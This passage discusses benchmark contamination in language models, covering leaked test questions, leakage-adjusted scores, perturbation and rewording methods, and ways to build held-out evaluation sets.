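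Such leaks also happen outside deliberate experiments. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) on 20 benchmarks. Some of the models wrote out complete test questions, with options and answers, that were not in their prompts. The paper proposes a score that marks every leaked question as wrong. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, including 95 of 100 leaked ones, its adjusted score is 60.5%. This is a cautious, low estimate, because the model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. Excluding all 100 leaked questions would give 67.2%.

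*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites earlier research in which overlap between test and training data affected some models more than others. It also notes that inflated scores don't necessarily change how models rank.

Adding fresh typing errors to a leaked question offers little protection, because a model that has memorised the question can probably recognise it through the errors, much as an image network can recognise its training pictures through fresh noise. Rewording the question may not be enough either. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions can remain in training data after developers remove the exact questions.

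Leaks also make perturbation results harder to interpret. *Test of Time* (2025) describes how researchers often look for contamination by altering benchmark questions and checking whether a model's score falls. Brittlebench treats the same kind of fall as sensitivity to the prompt. Perturbing both old questions and questions written after the model's training ended could help separate the two. A model that is only sensitive to wording should lose accuracy on both sets, while one that has memorised the test should lose more on the old questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found few cases where one version stood out from the rest, and took this as a sign that contamination had little effect on their results.

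Generating rewordings during the test keeps their exact text out of earlier training data, but the model then receives prompts that nobody has checked. If each model gets its own rewordings, one model may also score higher because its set is easier, a problem that giving every model the same rewordings avoids. A reasonable compromise is to generate typing errors and format changes from recorded seeds, and to write the rewordings in advance, have people check them, and keep some unpublished. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) also recommends that benchmark makers hold back some questions and test for contamination.

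A program can also generate tasks from a template. If a problem says Mia's box holds 15 pens instead of 12, a memorised answer of "8" is wrong. Changing the numbers this way isn't a corruption, because it changes the correct answer. It can also change the difficulty, since a third of 12 is easier to work out than a seventh of 91.
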